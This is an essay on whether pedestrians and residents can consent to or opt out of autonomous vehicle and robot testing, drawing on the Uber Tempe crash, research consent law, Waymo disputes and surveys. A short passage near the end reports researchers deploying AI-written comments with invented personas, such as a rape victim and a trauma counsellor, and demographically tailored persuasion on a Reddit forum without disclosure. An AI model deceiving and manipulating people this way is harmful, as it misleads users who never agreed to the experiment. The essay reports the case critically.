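Millar and Heppner illustrate these requirements with a Facebook experiment that changed how many positive or negative posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether moods spread online. Facebook could have shown each user a notice and left the feeds unchanged for those who refused. Millar and Heppner count pedestrians and cyclists among the people put at risk by road tests. But they do not explain how a pedestrian would receive such a notice or what a car should do if she refused, so their consent principle is still only an aim for bystanders.

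The medical comparison also blurs the difference between drivers and other road users. The philosopher Peter Singer once compared Tesla's driver-assistance software to experimental surgery, in which early patients may die but must consent first. When a journalist then asked whether Tesla had its drivers' consent, Defector's *How Not To Interrogate The Ethics Of Tesla's Busted Autopilot Technology* called that "the complete wrong question". Unlike other road users, the driver has at least bought the car and switched the software on.

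A pedestrian near an autonomous vehicle is more like a bystander to a medical trial than a patient in one. For example, a volunteer who receives a live vaccine might pass the virus to a partner. Researchers should keep that risk low, but American consent rules focus on the volunteer and generally don't require the partner's agreement, so medicine hasn't solved the problem of bystanders either.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

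The crash in Tempe is Millar and Heppner's main example from the road. The fullest account of it is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's software was approaching at about 44 miles an hour, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The only person in the car was an employee, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

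| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged her to be outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Expected her to stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was moving along the next lane |
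| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The employee grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. She died at the scene.

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them.

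Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The human operator was supposed to handle such emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

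The Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic brakes could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Millar and Heppner repeat an early explanation that Uber wanted to avoid erratic behaviour. The NTSB explains more specifically that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes could not rank competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The factory brakes avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running both systems together, so the conflict could have been fixed before anyone died.

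Uber had also weakened its human safeguards. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB concluded that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

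Uber's Tempe operation was clearly a test, since its purpose was to try out the software and gather data for improving it. Yet the case is much better evidence for Millar and Heppner's other principles than for consent. The car would not have braked even if Herzberg had agreed to the test. Notices along the road might not have made a difference either, since the median already had four signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk.

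The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review each application. Arizona had required no such application from Uber. The NTSB's proposal did not involve asking pedestrians for consent. The expert group is close to the review board that Handel and Johnson wanted in 2015, except that it would include no representatives of the public.

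### What research law requires

American rules on research with people would not have required Uber to ask for Herzberg's consent either. Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* explains that the main federal policy, the Common Rule, covers any "systematic investigation" designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, explicitly including testing and evaluation. UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* defines a *human subject* as a living person about whom an investigator gathers and studies information by interacting or intervening with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

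A road test could arguably meet these definitions, but a company may want only to improve its own product, which isn't obviously generalizable knowledge. A person walking down a public street also usually can't expect that nobody will observe or record her, so footage of her may not count as private information. She would more clearly be a subject if the company staged encounters to study how she reacted.

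The bigger obstacle is that the Common Rule applies only to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates and has brought under the policy (section 46.101). Uber was paying for its own tests, and a state's permission to drive does not make them federal research. The federal Department of Transportation has adopted the Common Rule, so a similar study that it funded might need a review board's approval.

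Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but separate Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules cover those trials. Guidance from Marshall University notes that these rules apply to experiments with a "test article", meaning a product that the FDA regulates, such as a drug or a medical device. The FDA does not regulate cars. The law therefore treats the two industries differently because of the FDA's jurisdiction, not because anyone has found that cars are safer to test. This supports Millar and Heppner's complaint about unequal treatment, but it does not show that equal treatment would mean asking every pedestrian for consent.

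Even where the Common Rule applies, a review board can waive or alter consent under section 46.116. CSUSM's *Waiver Regulations* lists four conditions from an older version of the rule. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study must be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers must also give subjects relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. The current rule adds a condition about identifiable information, and the FDA adopted five matching criteria for certain minimal-risk trials that it regulates.

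*Minimal risk* means, roughly, no more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life, which on a city street includes traffic. A robotaxi service with Waymo's record might well meet that standard. Uber's 2018 test almost certainly would not have, because it relied on one distracted operator and the car's factory automatic emergency braking was disabled. A review board would have to decide before the cars had built up a safety record.

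Columbia University's *Waiver or Alteration of the Elements of Consent* describes a separate consent waiver for studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. A private robotaxi company would struggle to qualify, even with a state permit, but a city testing driverless buses might have a better claim.

The law also allows some much riskier research without consent. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot agree to an experimental treatment, and there may be no time to find a relative. Section 50.24 of the FDA's regulations lets researchers treat such patients anyway. The agency's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) described this rule as a "narrow exception." Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and must stand to benefit directly from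 the research.

Instead of asking the patient, researchers must then get written authorisation from the FDA and approval from a review board. According to the FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, they must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which its subjects will come, and publicly disclose information about the study before it starts and after it ends. During a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the 2000s, residents who objected could wear a bracelet to refuse it in advance.

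Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* comments that "in essence the community 'consents'" to such research. This overstates the rule, which requires only consultation.

In both emergency research and road testing, nobody can identify the people affected in advance. But an emergency patient is already in grave danger and may be saved by the treatment, while a healthy pedestrian does not need the test car's help and is awake and able to consent or refuse. The emergency research exception would not cover a robotaxi even if the FDA regulated cars, but it is a precedent for requiring a company to approach a community when it cannot approach each person.

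### Two trash barrels in New York

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes a small study that shows how a review board handles bystanders. In the summers of 2022 and 2023, the researchers deployed two wheeled trash-barrel robots in public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, for 20 hours in all. The robots looked autonomous, but two hidden researchers steered them with game controllers, and a third interviewed people who had interacted with them.

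The team did not put up posters or hand out flyers beforehand, because advance notice might have kept some people away from the plaza and attracted others who came just for the robots. It altered the usual consent procedure under the provision for minimal-risk research. The researchers asked people who had actively engaged with a robot for their consent afterwards, and for permission to use any footage of them. They recorded spoken agreement because signed forms would have been the only record linking participants to the study. They did not ask passers-by for consent, following the usual practice in public field research. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some might consider the hidden operators a form of deception.

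So research ethics does not require every bystander's consent. A company that asked everyone on the street for consent before sending out a robot would be doing more than the university researchers did.

However, the exemption depended on the risk being minimal. Each barrel moved only while an operator held down a button, and its motors shut off if it lost contact for a second. Nothing in the study suggests that a board would apply the same exemption to a two-ton car at 44 miles an hour. People were also asked for consent only afterwards, so those who refused could keep their images and words out of the research but had already met the robot.

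The researchers had insurance against damage by the robots and written permission from the business improvement districts that managed the plazas. The districts could give permission for the use of the sites, but it is less clear that they could consent for everyone who used them. When the team temporarily moved the robots to a triangular traffic island, with a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, people complained that the robots put them at risk. Bu and colleagues concluded that the robots had disrupted unspoken rules about how pedestrians moved through the space. They also warned that people who dislike a robot may quietly avoid it, so interviews only with people who engage with it will miss some objections.

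### Would a drug trial have been stopped?

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post by Schneier, discusses two opposing arguments that compare autonomous vehicles to medical trials. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times argued that driverless cars were a public health breakthrough. Researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, and the neurosurgeon thought autonomous cars had reached that point. An author of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* argued that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse the deaths by saying that people would die from cancer anyway.

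Schneier finds both arguments compelling, but the second is weak as it stands. As one of his readers pointed out, people do die during cancer trials, and the trials stop, roughly speaking, when deaths in the treated group exceed those in the control group. By that standard, a death in a robotaxi crash is a reason to investigate, but not by itself a reason to stop.

The neurosurgeon's comparison has a different weakness, which is that patients in a medical trial normally consent to join it. Striking results may justify offering the treatment to everyone else, but they do not show that the researchers could have enrolled the first patients without their consent.

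The argument that autonomous cars replace a greater danger is also weak for early tests. Uber's car in Tempe was driving laps with no passengers, so it replaced nobody's trip. It added a risk for people on Mill Avenue in the hope of making roads safer for others later. Medical ethicists are especially wary of research that exposes people to risk with no prospect of benefiting them, so the case for considering bystanders test subjects is strongest during early tests.

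Road testing also lacks a proper control group, because no one randomly assigns streets to robotaxis or human drivers. This makes the results less certain, but road testing can still count as research because the Common Rule's definition doesn't require a control group.

A more serious objection is that the test has no definite set of subjects. Unlike a drug trial, which has a list of participants, a road test involves everyone who happens to come near the car, including people who will never know it was there. An ethics board could still review the test, as it did the trash barrels, but its review would not make those people enrolled volunteers.

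Developers cannot avoid this problem by proving their cars safe before putting them on public roads. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from the research organisation RAND that Schneier quotes, calculates that this would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. To see where the lower figure comes from, suppose human drivers are involved in 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American rate at the time. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have a chance of about e^(−0.011*n*) of driving *n* million miles without a death, which drops below 5% at around 270 million miles. A company would have to drive that far without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer. Waymo's driverless fleet reached that distance only in 2026, after years of public service.

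Simulations, test tracks and attentive safety drivers can remove much of the early danger, but they can't supply the final evidence of safety. The public will therefore be exposed to some of the uncertainty, whether or not anyone calls it an experiment.

### When does a technology stop being experimental?

The hardest objection to the guinea-pig argument is that there is no clear point at which testing ends. Uber's laps were plainly a test. Waymo sells rides to the public, but it also learns from them and keeps changing its software. If learning from use makes something an experiment, most new car models and road layouts are experiments too. But a company could avoid scrutiny by charging a fare if selling a service were enough to end the experiment.

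Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, offers a more useful test in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they cannot readily assess its risks and benefits. The test does not depend on the company's intentions or its legal permit, and a pedestrian can learn little from Tesla's "beta" label about whether a car meets it. By this definition, a robotaxi service can become less experimental in a city where it has driven for years but remain highly experimental on icy roads or after a major software change.

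Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for introducing such a technology responsibly. Some are about learning safely. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the risks, monitor what happens, expand deliberately and be willing to stop. Others are about fairness, including extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

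Uber would have failed several of these conditions in Tempe. It failed to contain the risk when it switched off the factory automatic braking without fully replacing it, and it failed to monitor the risk when it left the operators' videos unwatched. It also removed the second employee to run more cars, which was close to the opposite of careful expansion. These faults would have been just as serious if every resident of Tempe had consented.

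Van de Poel does not require each person's informed consent, since getting it is often unworkable when a technology affects a whole community. He asks that the people exposed be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those people be able to influence how it is set up, run and stopped. Arizona's governor had allowed autonomous cars by executive order, which is a form of approval. But the state had not examined Uber's test, and the people on Mill Avenue had no evident way to influence it.

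He also asks that people be able to withdraw. A patient can leave a drug trial by declining the next dose, and the trial goes on without her. A pedestrian could withdraw only by staying off the streets the cars use or getting the cars to keep away from her.

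## Could a pedestrian or a resident opt out in practice?

An opt-out has to exempt the person who refuses without stopping the machines for everyone else. A bystander might avoid the machines, carry a signal for them to avoid her, get a street closed to them, or have recordings of herself blurred or deleted. She can already try to avoid them, though the burden falls on her. The other methods work only if a company cooperates or a government requires it to.

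### Keeping out of the way

Pedestrians and residents can hardly avoid robotaxis entirely in a city where the cars operate. Waymo publishes a map of its service area, but the map doesn't show which streets the cars will use on a given morning. Traffic can also change from one day to the next. Ben Baum of Palo Alto, California, typically saw Waymos pass his house several times an hour, but one Saturday in November 2025 he counted about 50 passes in roughly an hour, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Nobody asked for this* (2025).

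On a sidewalk, avoiding a robot means stepping aside for it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on more than 120 hours of fieldwork among delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, where pedestrians routinely made way while the robots held their course. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots.

The robots honked at people who stayed in their way or played a recorded request to let them pass, but drove silently around dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was absorbed in a phone, yet quietly went around a barking dog. The robots went around dogs even though a dog, like a person, may step sideways at the wrong moment. This suggests that they could often go around people too, so who gives way is partly a choice by their designers.

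People who work on these streets sometimes make way for the robots in advance. One cargo driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime and moved a cart aside for them. Street workers often called the robots admirable, so people who yield do not necessarily resent it.

This evidence has limits. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same fieldwork, and calls its findings partial. Neither paper counts how often people yielded or compares this with how often pedestrians yield to each other. Both districts were government-backed test areas, where company employees followed the robots and stepped in when something went wrong.

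Stepping aside takes most people a second or two, but it can be much harder for a wheelchair user. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, and ten worried about having to make way on a narrow sidewalk. Five thought they might have to back up or leave the sidewalk. Others expected to cross grass or uneven ground, take shelter by a house or shop, or change their route. One said that a wheelchair could sink into wet grass, and another wondered whether she could get back up onto the sidewalk.

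Opting out by moving away is hardest for people with limited mobility. A robot that stops for a wheelchair user may still block their path, and steering a manual wheelchair around it takes effort and time. Fourteen of the 15 participants reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk, though they were mostly imagining encounters from pictures and videos, not describing their own. About 80% were interested in using delivery robots themselves.

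### A signal to keep away

A pedestrian could instead carry a badge or phone that signals nearby machines to stay away from her. Part of the technology exists. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has defined a "personal safety message" that a pedestrian's device can use to broadcast her location to vehicles. The message is meant to help drivers and cars detect her, and no robotaxi company appears to offer a version that lets her refuse an encounter.

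It is also unclear what a car should do when a pedestrian refuses. Slowing down or leaving the pedestrian more room would help, but the pedestrian would still be exposed to the car. If the car stopped, it would block the road, and anyone with a transmitter could halt traffic. If it turned away, it would expose somebody on another street. The bracelets that let people refuse the PolyHeme trial in advance avoided this problem because paramedics could treat the wearer differently without affecting any other patient.

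A pedestrian who used a device to opt out would also have to buy or install it, keep it charged and perhaps broadcast her location to the company she wanted to avoid. Young children and people without smartphones would probably not have one.

A signal is more promising for sidewalk robots, which are slow and can usually wait somewhere else. Several of the people Han and colleagues interviewed wanted a button or voice command that would make a robot leave the sidewalk. Others preferred an app, so they would not have to stop and deal with the robot. One person feared that the robot would not understand some accents. Obeying such a command would delay one delivery by a minute or so, which is worth it to clear a curb cut.

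A pedestrian's opt-out badge would also need legal backing to make companies obey it. Web browsers have offered a "Do Not Track" signal since the early 2010s, but most websites ignored it because few laws required them to honour it. California now requires businesses to treat a newer signal, Global Privacy Control, as a refusal to have personal data sold or shared.

### Closing a street

Companies can already use a geofence to keep their cars off a particular street, and emergency services in California can now order them to do so. Residents have no comparable power, but they can complain, and sometimes this works.

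Waymo has been mapping London streets with safety drivers at the wheel. From May 2026, its cars repeatedly entered Elder Street, a cul-de-sac in Spitalfields, in the early morning and reversed out. The company apologised and blocked the street on its system, according to the BBC's *'Lost Waymo test car keeps waking us up'*. In June, another car got in by a connecting road and woke the residents at 5:30 a.m. Waymo apologised again and blocked more nearby roads.

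Blocking one street can send the cars down another. When Baum complained about the traffic in Palo Alto, Waymo found that a temporary restriction on a nearby street had pushed cars onto his. It lifted the restriction, presumably sending some cars back to the other street. According to The Robot Report, Waymo gave a similar reason in 2021 for sending up to 50 cars a day into a dead end in San Francisco. The city's Slow Streets programme had limited through traffic on certain residential streets, which apparently increased traffic on the dead end.

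People who try to close a street themselves can make the traffic worse. In 2026, residents of northwest Atlanta told WSB-TV, a local station, that as many as 50 Waymo cars had driven through their neighbourhood in an hour, usually early in the morning. When a neighbour tried to block the entrance to a cul-de-sac, the cars backed up along the street, according to Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*.

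Some complaints concern parking rather than routes. In 2024, Waymo cars disturbed people living near a San Francisco parking lot by repeatedly reversing and honking at night, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* (2026). The company updated the software to reduce the noise and kept using the lot. Residents of Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, objected to Waymo cars parking on their blocks at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026).

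The longest dispute is over two charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica. Waymo began using them in November 2024, and neighbours complained of humming, reversing beeps, flashing lights and traffic in the alley. A year later, the city council voted 6–0 to order an end to overnight operations. Waymo did not comply and sued the city, which then sued Waymo (Hall, 2026, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*).

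In July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the judge found that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, which could still offer rides at night using cars charged by day. In September, however, the appeal court suspended the order while Waymo appeals, so the quiet nights that neighbours had waited 20 months for lasted less than two months.

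The Santa Monica order would have spared the neighbours with little inconvenience to riders, as a good opt-out should. But no resident could have obtained it simply by refusing. It took a city council, lawyers and evidence of a public nuisance, a legal wrong that interferes with the comfort of a community. Without such help, Baum used an online form to complain to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars. He had heard nothing two days after the traffic returned to normal. When the Mountain View Voice asked about testing in residential areas, the department suggested contacting Waymo.

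Schools have an obvious case for a geofence at certain hours. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, because Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The district could only ask, and Waymo kept operating and relied on software changes instead.

### If any household could close its block

Suppose a city let any household close its block to robotaxis, and each block had 40 households. If each household independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a block would have about a 67% chance of staying open (0.99⁴⁰). A route of ten such blocks would be fully open only if none of the 400 households objected, which has about a 2% chance of happening. If each household's chance of objecting were 5%, only about 13% of blocks would stay open.

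Under majority rule, a block closes only if at least 21 of its 40 households object.

| Households objecting | Blocks open if one household can close them | Ten-block routes fully open | Blocks open under majority rule | Ten-block routes fully open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 67% | 2% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 13% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 93% | 46% |

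A right of individual refusal thus lets a few people close most routes. Majority rule avoids this but doesn't protect scattered objectors. If 5% of households object, an average block has two objectors, who will lose every vote. Majority rule can also interrupt many routes well before most residents object. If 40% of households across the city are opposed, they will by chance form a majority on 7% of blocks, enough to interrupt more than half of all ten-block routes.

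These figures overstate the disruption from closures because a car can take a detour. In 1980 the mathematician Harry Kesten completed a proof about an endless square grid in which each segment closes at random. If more than half the segments stay open, some of them link up into an endless network. Otherwise they form only separate pockets. With 40 households on each block, the proportion of open blocks drops below half when about 1.7% of households object. Real cities are finite and irregular, so the change would be less sharp, but a robotaxi service could probably route around the closures if 1% of households objected and not if 5% did.

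Detours would move robotaxis onto the streets that remained open. Even if the detours added no miles, each open block would carry about 1.5 times as many robotaxis if 1% of residents opted out, and nearly eight times as many if 5% did. Residents who had been content with an occasional car might then close their own blocks.

Nobody knows how many households would use such a right. Before Google launched Street View in 20 German cities in 2010, it let households ask for their homes to be blurred, and about 244,000, just under 3%, did so. At that rate, only 31% of blocks in the example would stay open to robotaxis. People might be more or less willing to ban a car than to blur a house, but opt-outs could break up the network even if the public were not unusually hostile.

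The calculation assumes that objectors are scattered at random, but they would be clustered, because neighbours share the same dead end or charging lot and talk to each other. Baum runs an email list on safety and other local matters for about 40 neighbours, which happens to be the size of the imagined block. Suppose that 1% of a city's households object but live eight to a block, on one block in 20. Then 95% of blocks stay open, and about 60% of ten-block routes are unobstructed even if the closed blocks are scattered. An individual veto would therefore obstruct far fewer routes if objectors were clustered, but a majority vote would still override all eight households on each affected block.

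A right for residents to close their own block would also not help pedestrians away from home. The San Diego pedestrian may live miles from the crossing where she meets the car, so she would have no say there.

A narrower right seems more practical. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a rider, so a city could let residents keep empty cars from waiting or parking on their block while still allowing pick-ups. It could also restrict empty cars only at night, as the Santa Monica judge did with the charging lots. Riders might wait a little longer, and the company would need somewhere else to put its cars, but a few objectors could get some relief without closing the street to everybody.

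### Refusing to be recorded

Letting bystanders refuse recording need not take any cars off the road, but the cars collect a lot of data. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo's cars have as many as 29 cameras. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, list other sensors common on autonomous vehicles, including radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Some vehicles also carry infrared cameras or experimental microphones. Software combines these data to work out what each object is, how big it is and where it is going. A passing car may therefore keep both a picture of a pedestrian and a record of her movements, and blurring removes only her face.

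In 2025, Los Angeles police investigating a hit-and-run obtained video from a Waymo car that had a clear view of the crime. Protesters in the city vandalised Waymo cars the same year, apparently angry that police might use the footage against them, although Neuman notes there is no evidence that they did. It is hard to tell how often police get such video. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases, but those figures cover all its platforms worldwide.

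A witness with a dashboard camera could have filmed the same crime, but Waymo has a fleet of cameras on the streets, and police can ask that one company for the footage.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a passer-by some power over footage that identifies her, because it counts as personal data. A company can process the footage without her consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that her own interests do not override, and this is the most likely legal basis for a robotaxi's cameras. But the company must tell people that it is recording, and Article 21 lets her object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If her objection succeeds, she can generally have the data erased. Britain kept these rights after leaving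 the EU, so the residents of Elder Street have them too.

A pedestrian's right to object is more useful against stored footage than against live detection, because a company has a much weaker case for keeping a clear picture of her face for months to train software.

The right would still be awkward to use. A pedestrian can hardly object to a recording before she meets the car, and afterwards the company has to find her in its footage. If it cannot identify her, Article 11 generally excuses it from complying unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. She could send the time, the place and a photograph of herself, but the company would then have more data about her than before. If it used facial recognition to search the footage, it would also be processing her biometric data.

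A pedestrian in San Diego would have less control over footage of themselves than one in London. Under California's privacy law, residents can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, subject to broad exceptions, but they have no general right to object to its collection.

Blurring everybody by default would avoid the need to search footage for people who had opted out. Google already blurs faces and licence plates on Street View, and Waymo does so in the driving data it releases to researchers. Robotaxi companies could do the same to any footage they store for more than a few days. They would pay for the computing, and might lose some useful detail, such as which way a pedestrian was looking. They would also need an exception for crashes, since an injured pedestrian might want the original video as evidence.

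Because asking everyone for consent is difficult, Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share some of the data with the public through a trusted organisation. They describe this as an imperfect proxy for informed consent and a way to compensate people for the risk. But a pedestrian who dislikes Waymo having a record of her movements may object even more if others receive a copy. Companies could share useful data and protect bystanders' privacy by releasing details of crashes and near misses without faces or other identifying information.

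### Where refusal is cheap

People can refuse a machine more easily when it contacts them individually. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A caller therefore generally needs a person's prior consent to call their mobile phone with such a voice, except in emergencies. If the caller breaks this rule, the person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

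This rule treats silence as refusal, so people do not have to opt out. A company can comply by calling only people who have consented. Under the same rule, a robotaxi could not operate on public streets, because it would pass pedestrians who had not consented.

Website owners can also refuse automated visitors with little effort. They can list unwelcome programs in a file called robots.txt, which automated visitors are supposed to check before reading a site. Software developers have used it since 1994, but compliance is voluntary and the file does not block programs that ignore it. Website owners control their sites, just as a householder controls the garden path and can send a robot away, but a person who writes on somebody else's site cannot edit its robots.txt file.

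Members of an online forum share a space more as pedestrians do, and some forums ban bots on behalf of all members. One example was r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Its rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Researchers at the University of Zurich broke that rule for about four months, starting in late 2024. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments to test how well AI could change people's minds. The AI's personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to help tailor the argument to them.

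The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers acknowledged breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that the experiment would not have worked if people had known. They also said they had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

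The forum's members had already refused through a rule that covered the whole forum, and the researchers could easily have obeyed it. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team agreed not to publish, but the members could not take back the conversations.

They also had no reliable way to notice the breach as it happened. A ban on robotaxis would be easier to enforce in this respect, because people can see and hear the cars. Chris Lloyd, who lives on Elder Street, told the BBC that he knew "instantly" from the noise that a Waymo car had come back.

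## What do people say they want when they are asked?

Most surveys about autonomous vehicles treat people as possible customers and ask whether they would ride in one or trust one. A few are more relevant to consent because they ask what people want as citizens, or as road users who will encounter the vehicles without riding in them.

### A say for the community

The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey covered 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that three in four agreed that communities should have a say in the use of AI in transportation. People who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were about as likely to agree as people who had not.

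That similarity matters because riders mostly like the cars. Nearly 72% of them said they would be comfortable riding alone in one. If three quarters of riders also want communities to have a say, then at least 47% must hold both views, so fear of the technology is not the only reason people want a say.

It is less clear how much power people had in mind. "A say" could mean a binding vote or a public hearing that the regulator then ignores. The statement covered all uses of AI in transportation, which could include traffic lights as well as robotaxis. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to agree, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. The result is good evidence that most Americans think the subject is their community's business, but weak evidence that they would accept fewer rides or slower progress in return for control.

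Wanting a say also does not imply wanting a veto. None of the survey's six statements about attitudes covered whether one person should be able to refuse. A fair question would have to mention the burden on others, for example by asking whether a resident should be able to keep robotaxis off her block when most of her neighbours want them there. Someone who wants a local vote could easily answer no.

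The survey also asked adults how comfortable they would be in four situations. Only 22% said they would be comfortable walking or biking near an autonomous vehicle, about 25% driving alongside one, and 25% riding in one alone. People do not seem to find the cars much easier to accept from the outside than as passengers. The five-point scale had a neutral middle, so the 78% who did not say they would be comfortable walking or biking near one include people who were neutral.

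Comfort is also a poor measure of consent. A cyclist may feel nervous beside buses and still want her city to run them, or feel safe beside a Waymo car but object to its cameras.

### Support from a clear majority

In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) asked 4,860 people in the UK in late 2021 whether they agreed with a more demanding statement, that self-driving vehicles should be introduced only if a clear majority of the public supports them, and 66% agreed. In their matching survey of 1,890 Americans in early 2022, 60% agreed. Few respondents could have encountered a driverless car, so most were saying what they wanted before they had any experience of the technology.

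Requiring majority support is much closer to collective consent than giving people "a say" is, because it would keep the vehicles off the road until most people backed them. Yet only 26% of the same respondents in the UK and 34% in the US expressed confidence in the public's role in decisions about the vehicles. At least 40% of the British sample must have wanted majority support without having that confidence.

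The two views are compatible. People may want the public to be able to stop a technology but want somebody else to write the rules, just as a patient can insist on her right to refuse an operation without thinking herself qualified to perform it. People were unsure who should write the rules. In the UK, 73% wanted national governments to regulate the vehicles, but only 43% had medium or high confidence in those governments. More people (51%) had medium or high confidence in the companies, even though 40% said they did not trust the companies to make the vehicles safe.

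Most respondents also thought self-driving vehicles were coming whether people wanted them or not (60% in the UK and 69% in the US). Those who thought so were more likely to favour developing the technology, with a correlation of 0.41 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Tennant and colleagues suggest that some of this support may be passive. If so, companies that cite it as public approval are counting some people who have given up objecting.

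The conditions people attached are more revealing than their general attitudes. In the UK, 86% said it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, and 91% said companies must be able to explain what their vehicles do. After a collision, 82% wanted the vehicle kept off the road until investigators had finished, and 69% thought an independent regulator should be able to ban every vehicle of the same type in the meantime. In the US, 72% and 56% supported these two measures. Only about a fifth to a quarter of each sample answered the questions about explanations and collisions.

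These answers suggest that people think permission can be suspended after a crash. The last measure would be drastic if a regulator used it after every injury crash. At Waymo's overall rate of such crashes, its California fleet would have had one about every four days in the third quarter of 2026, so banning the whole fleet each time would keep it off the road permanently. But people who supported this power may have been imagining a rare disaster, and they agreed only that a regulator should have it, not that the regulator should always use it.

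Fewer people wanted to keep self-driving and human-driven vehicles on separate roads. Tennant and colleagues report the UK share as 43% in their summary but 32% in their detailed results. In the US, 29% wanted separation and 36% opposed it.

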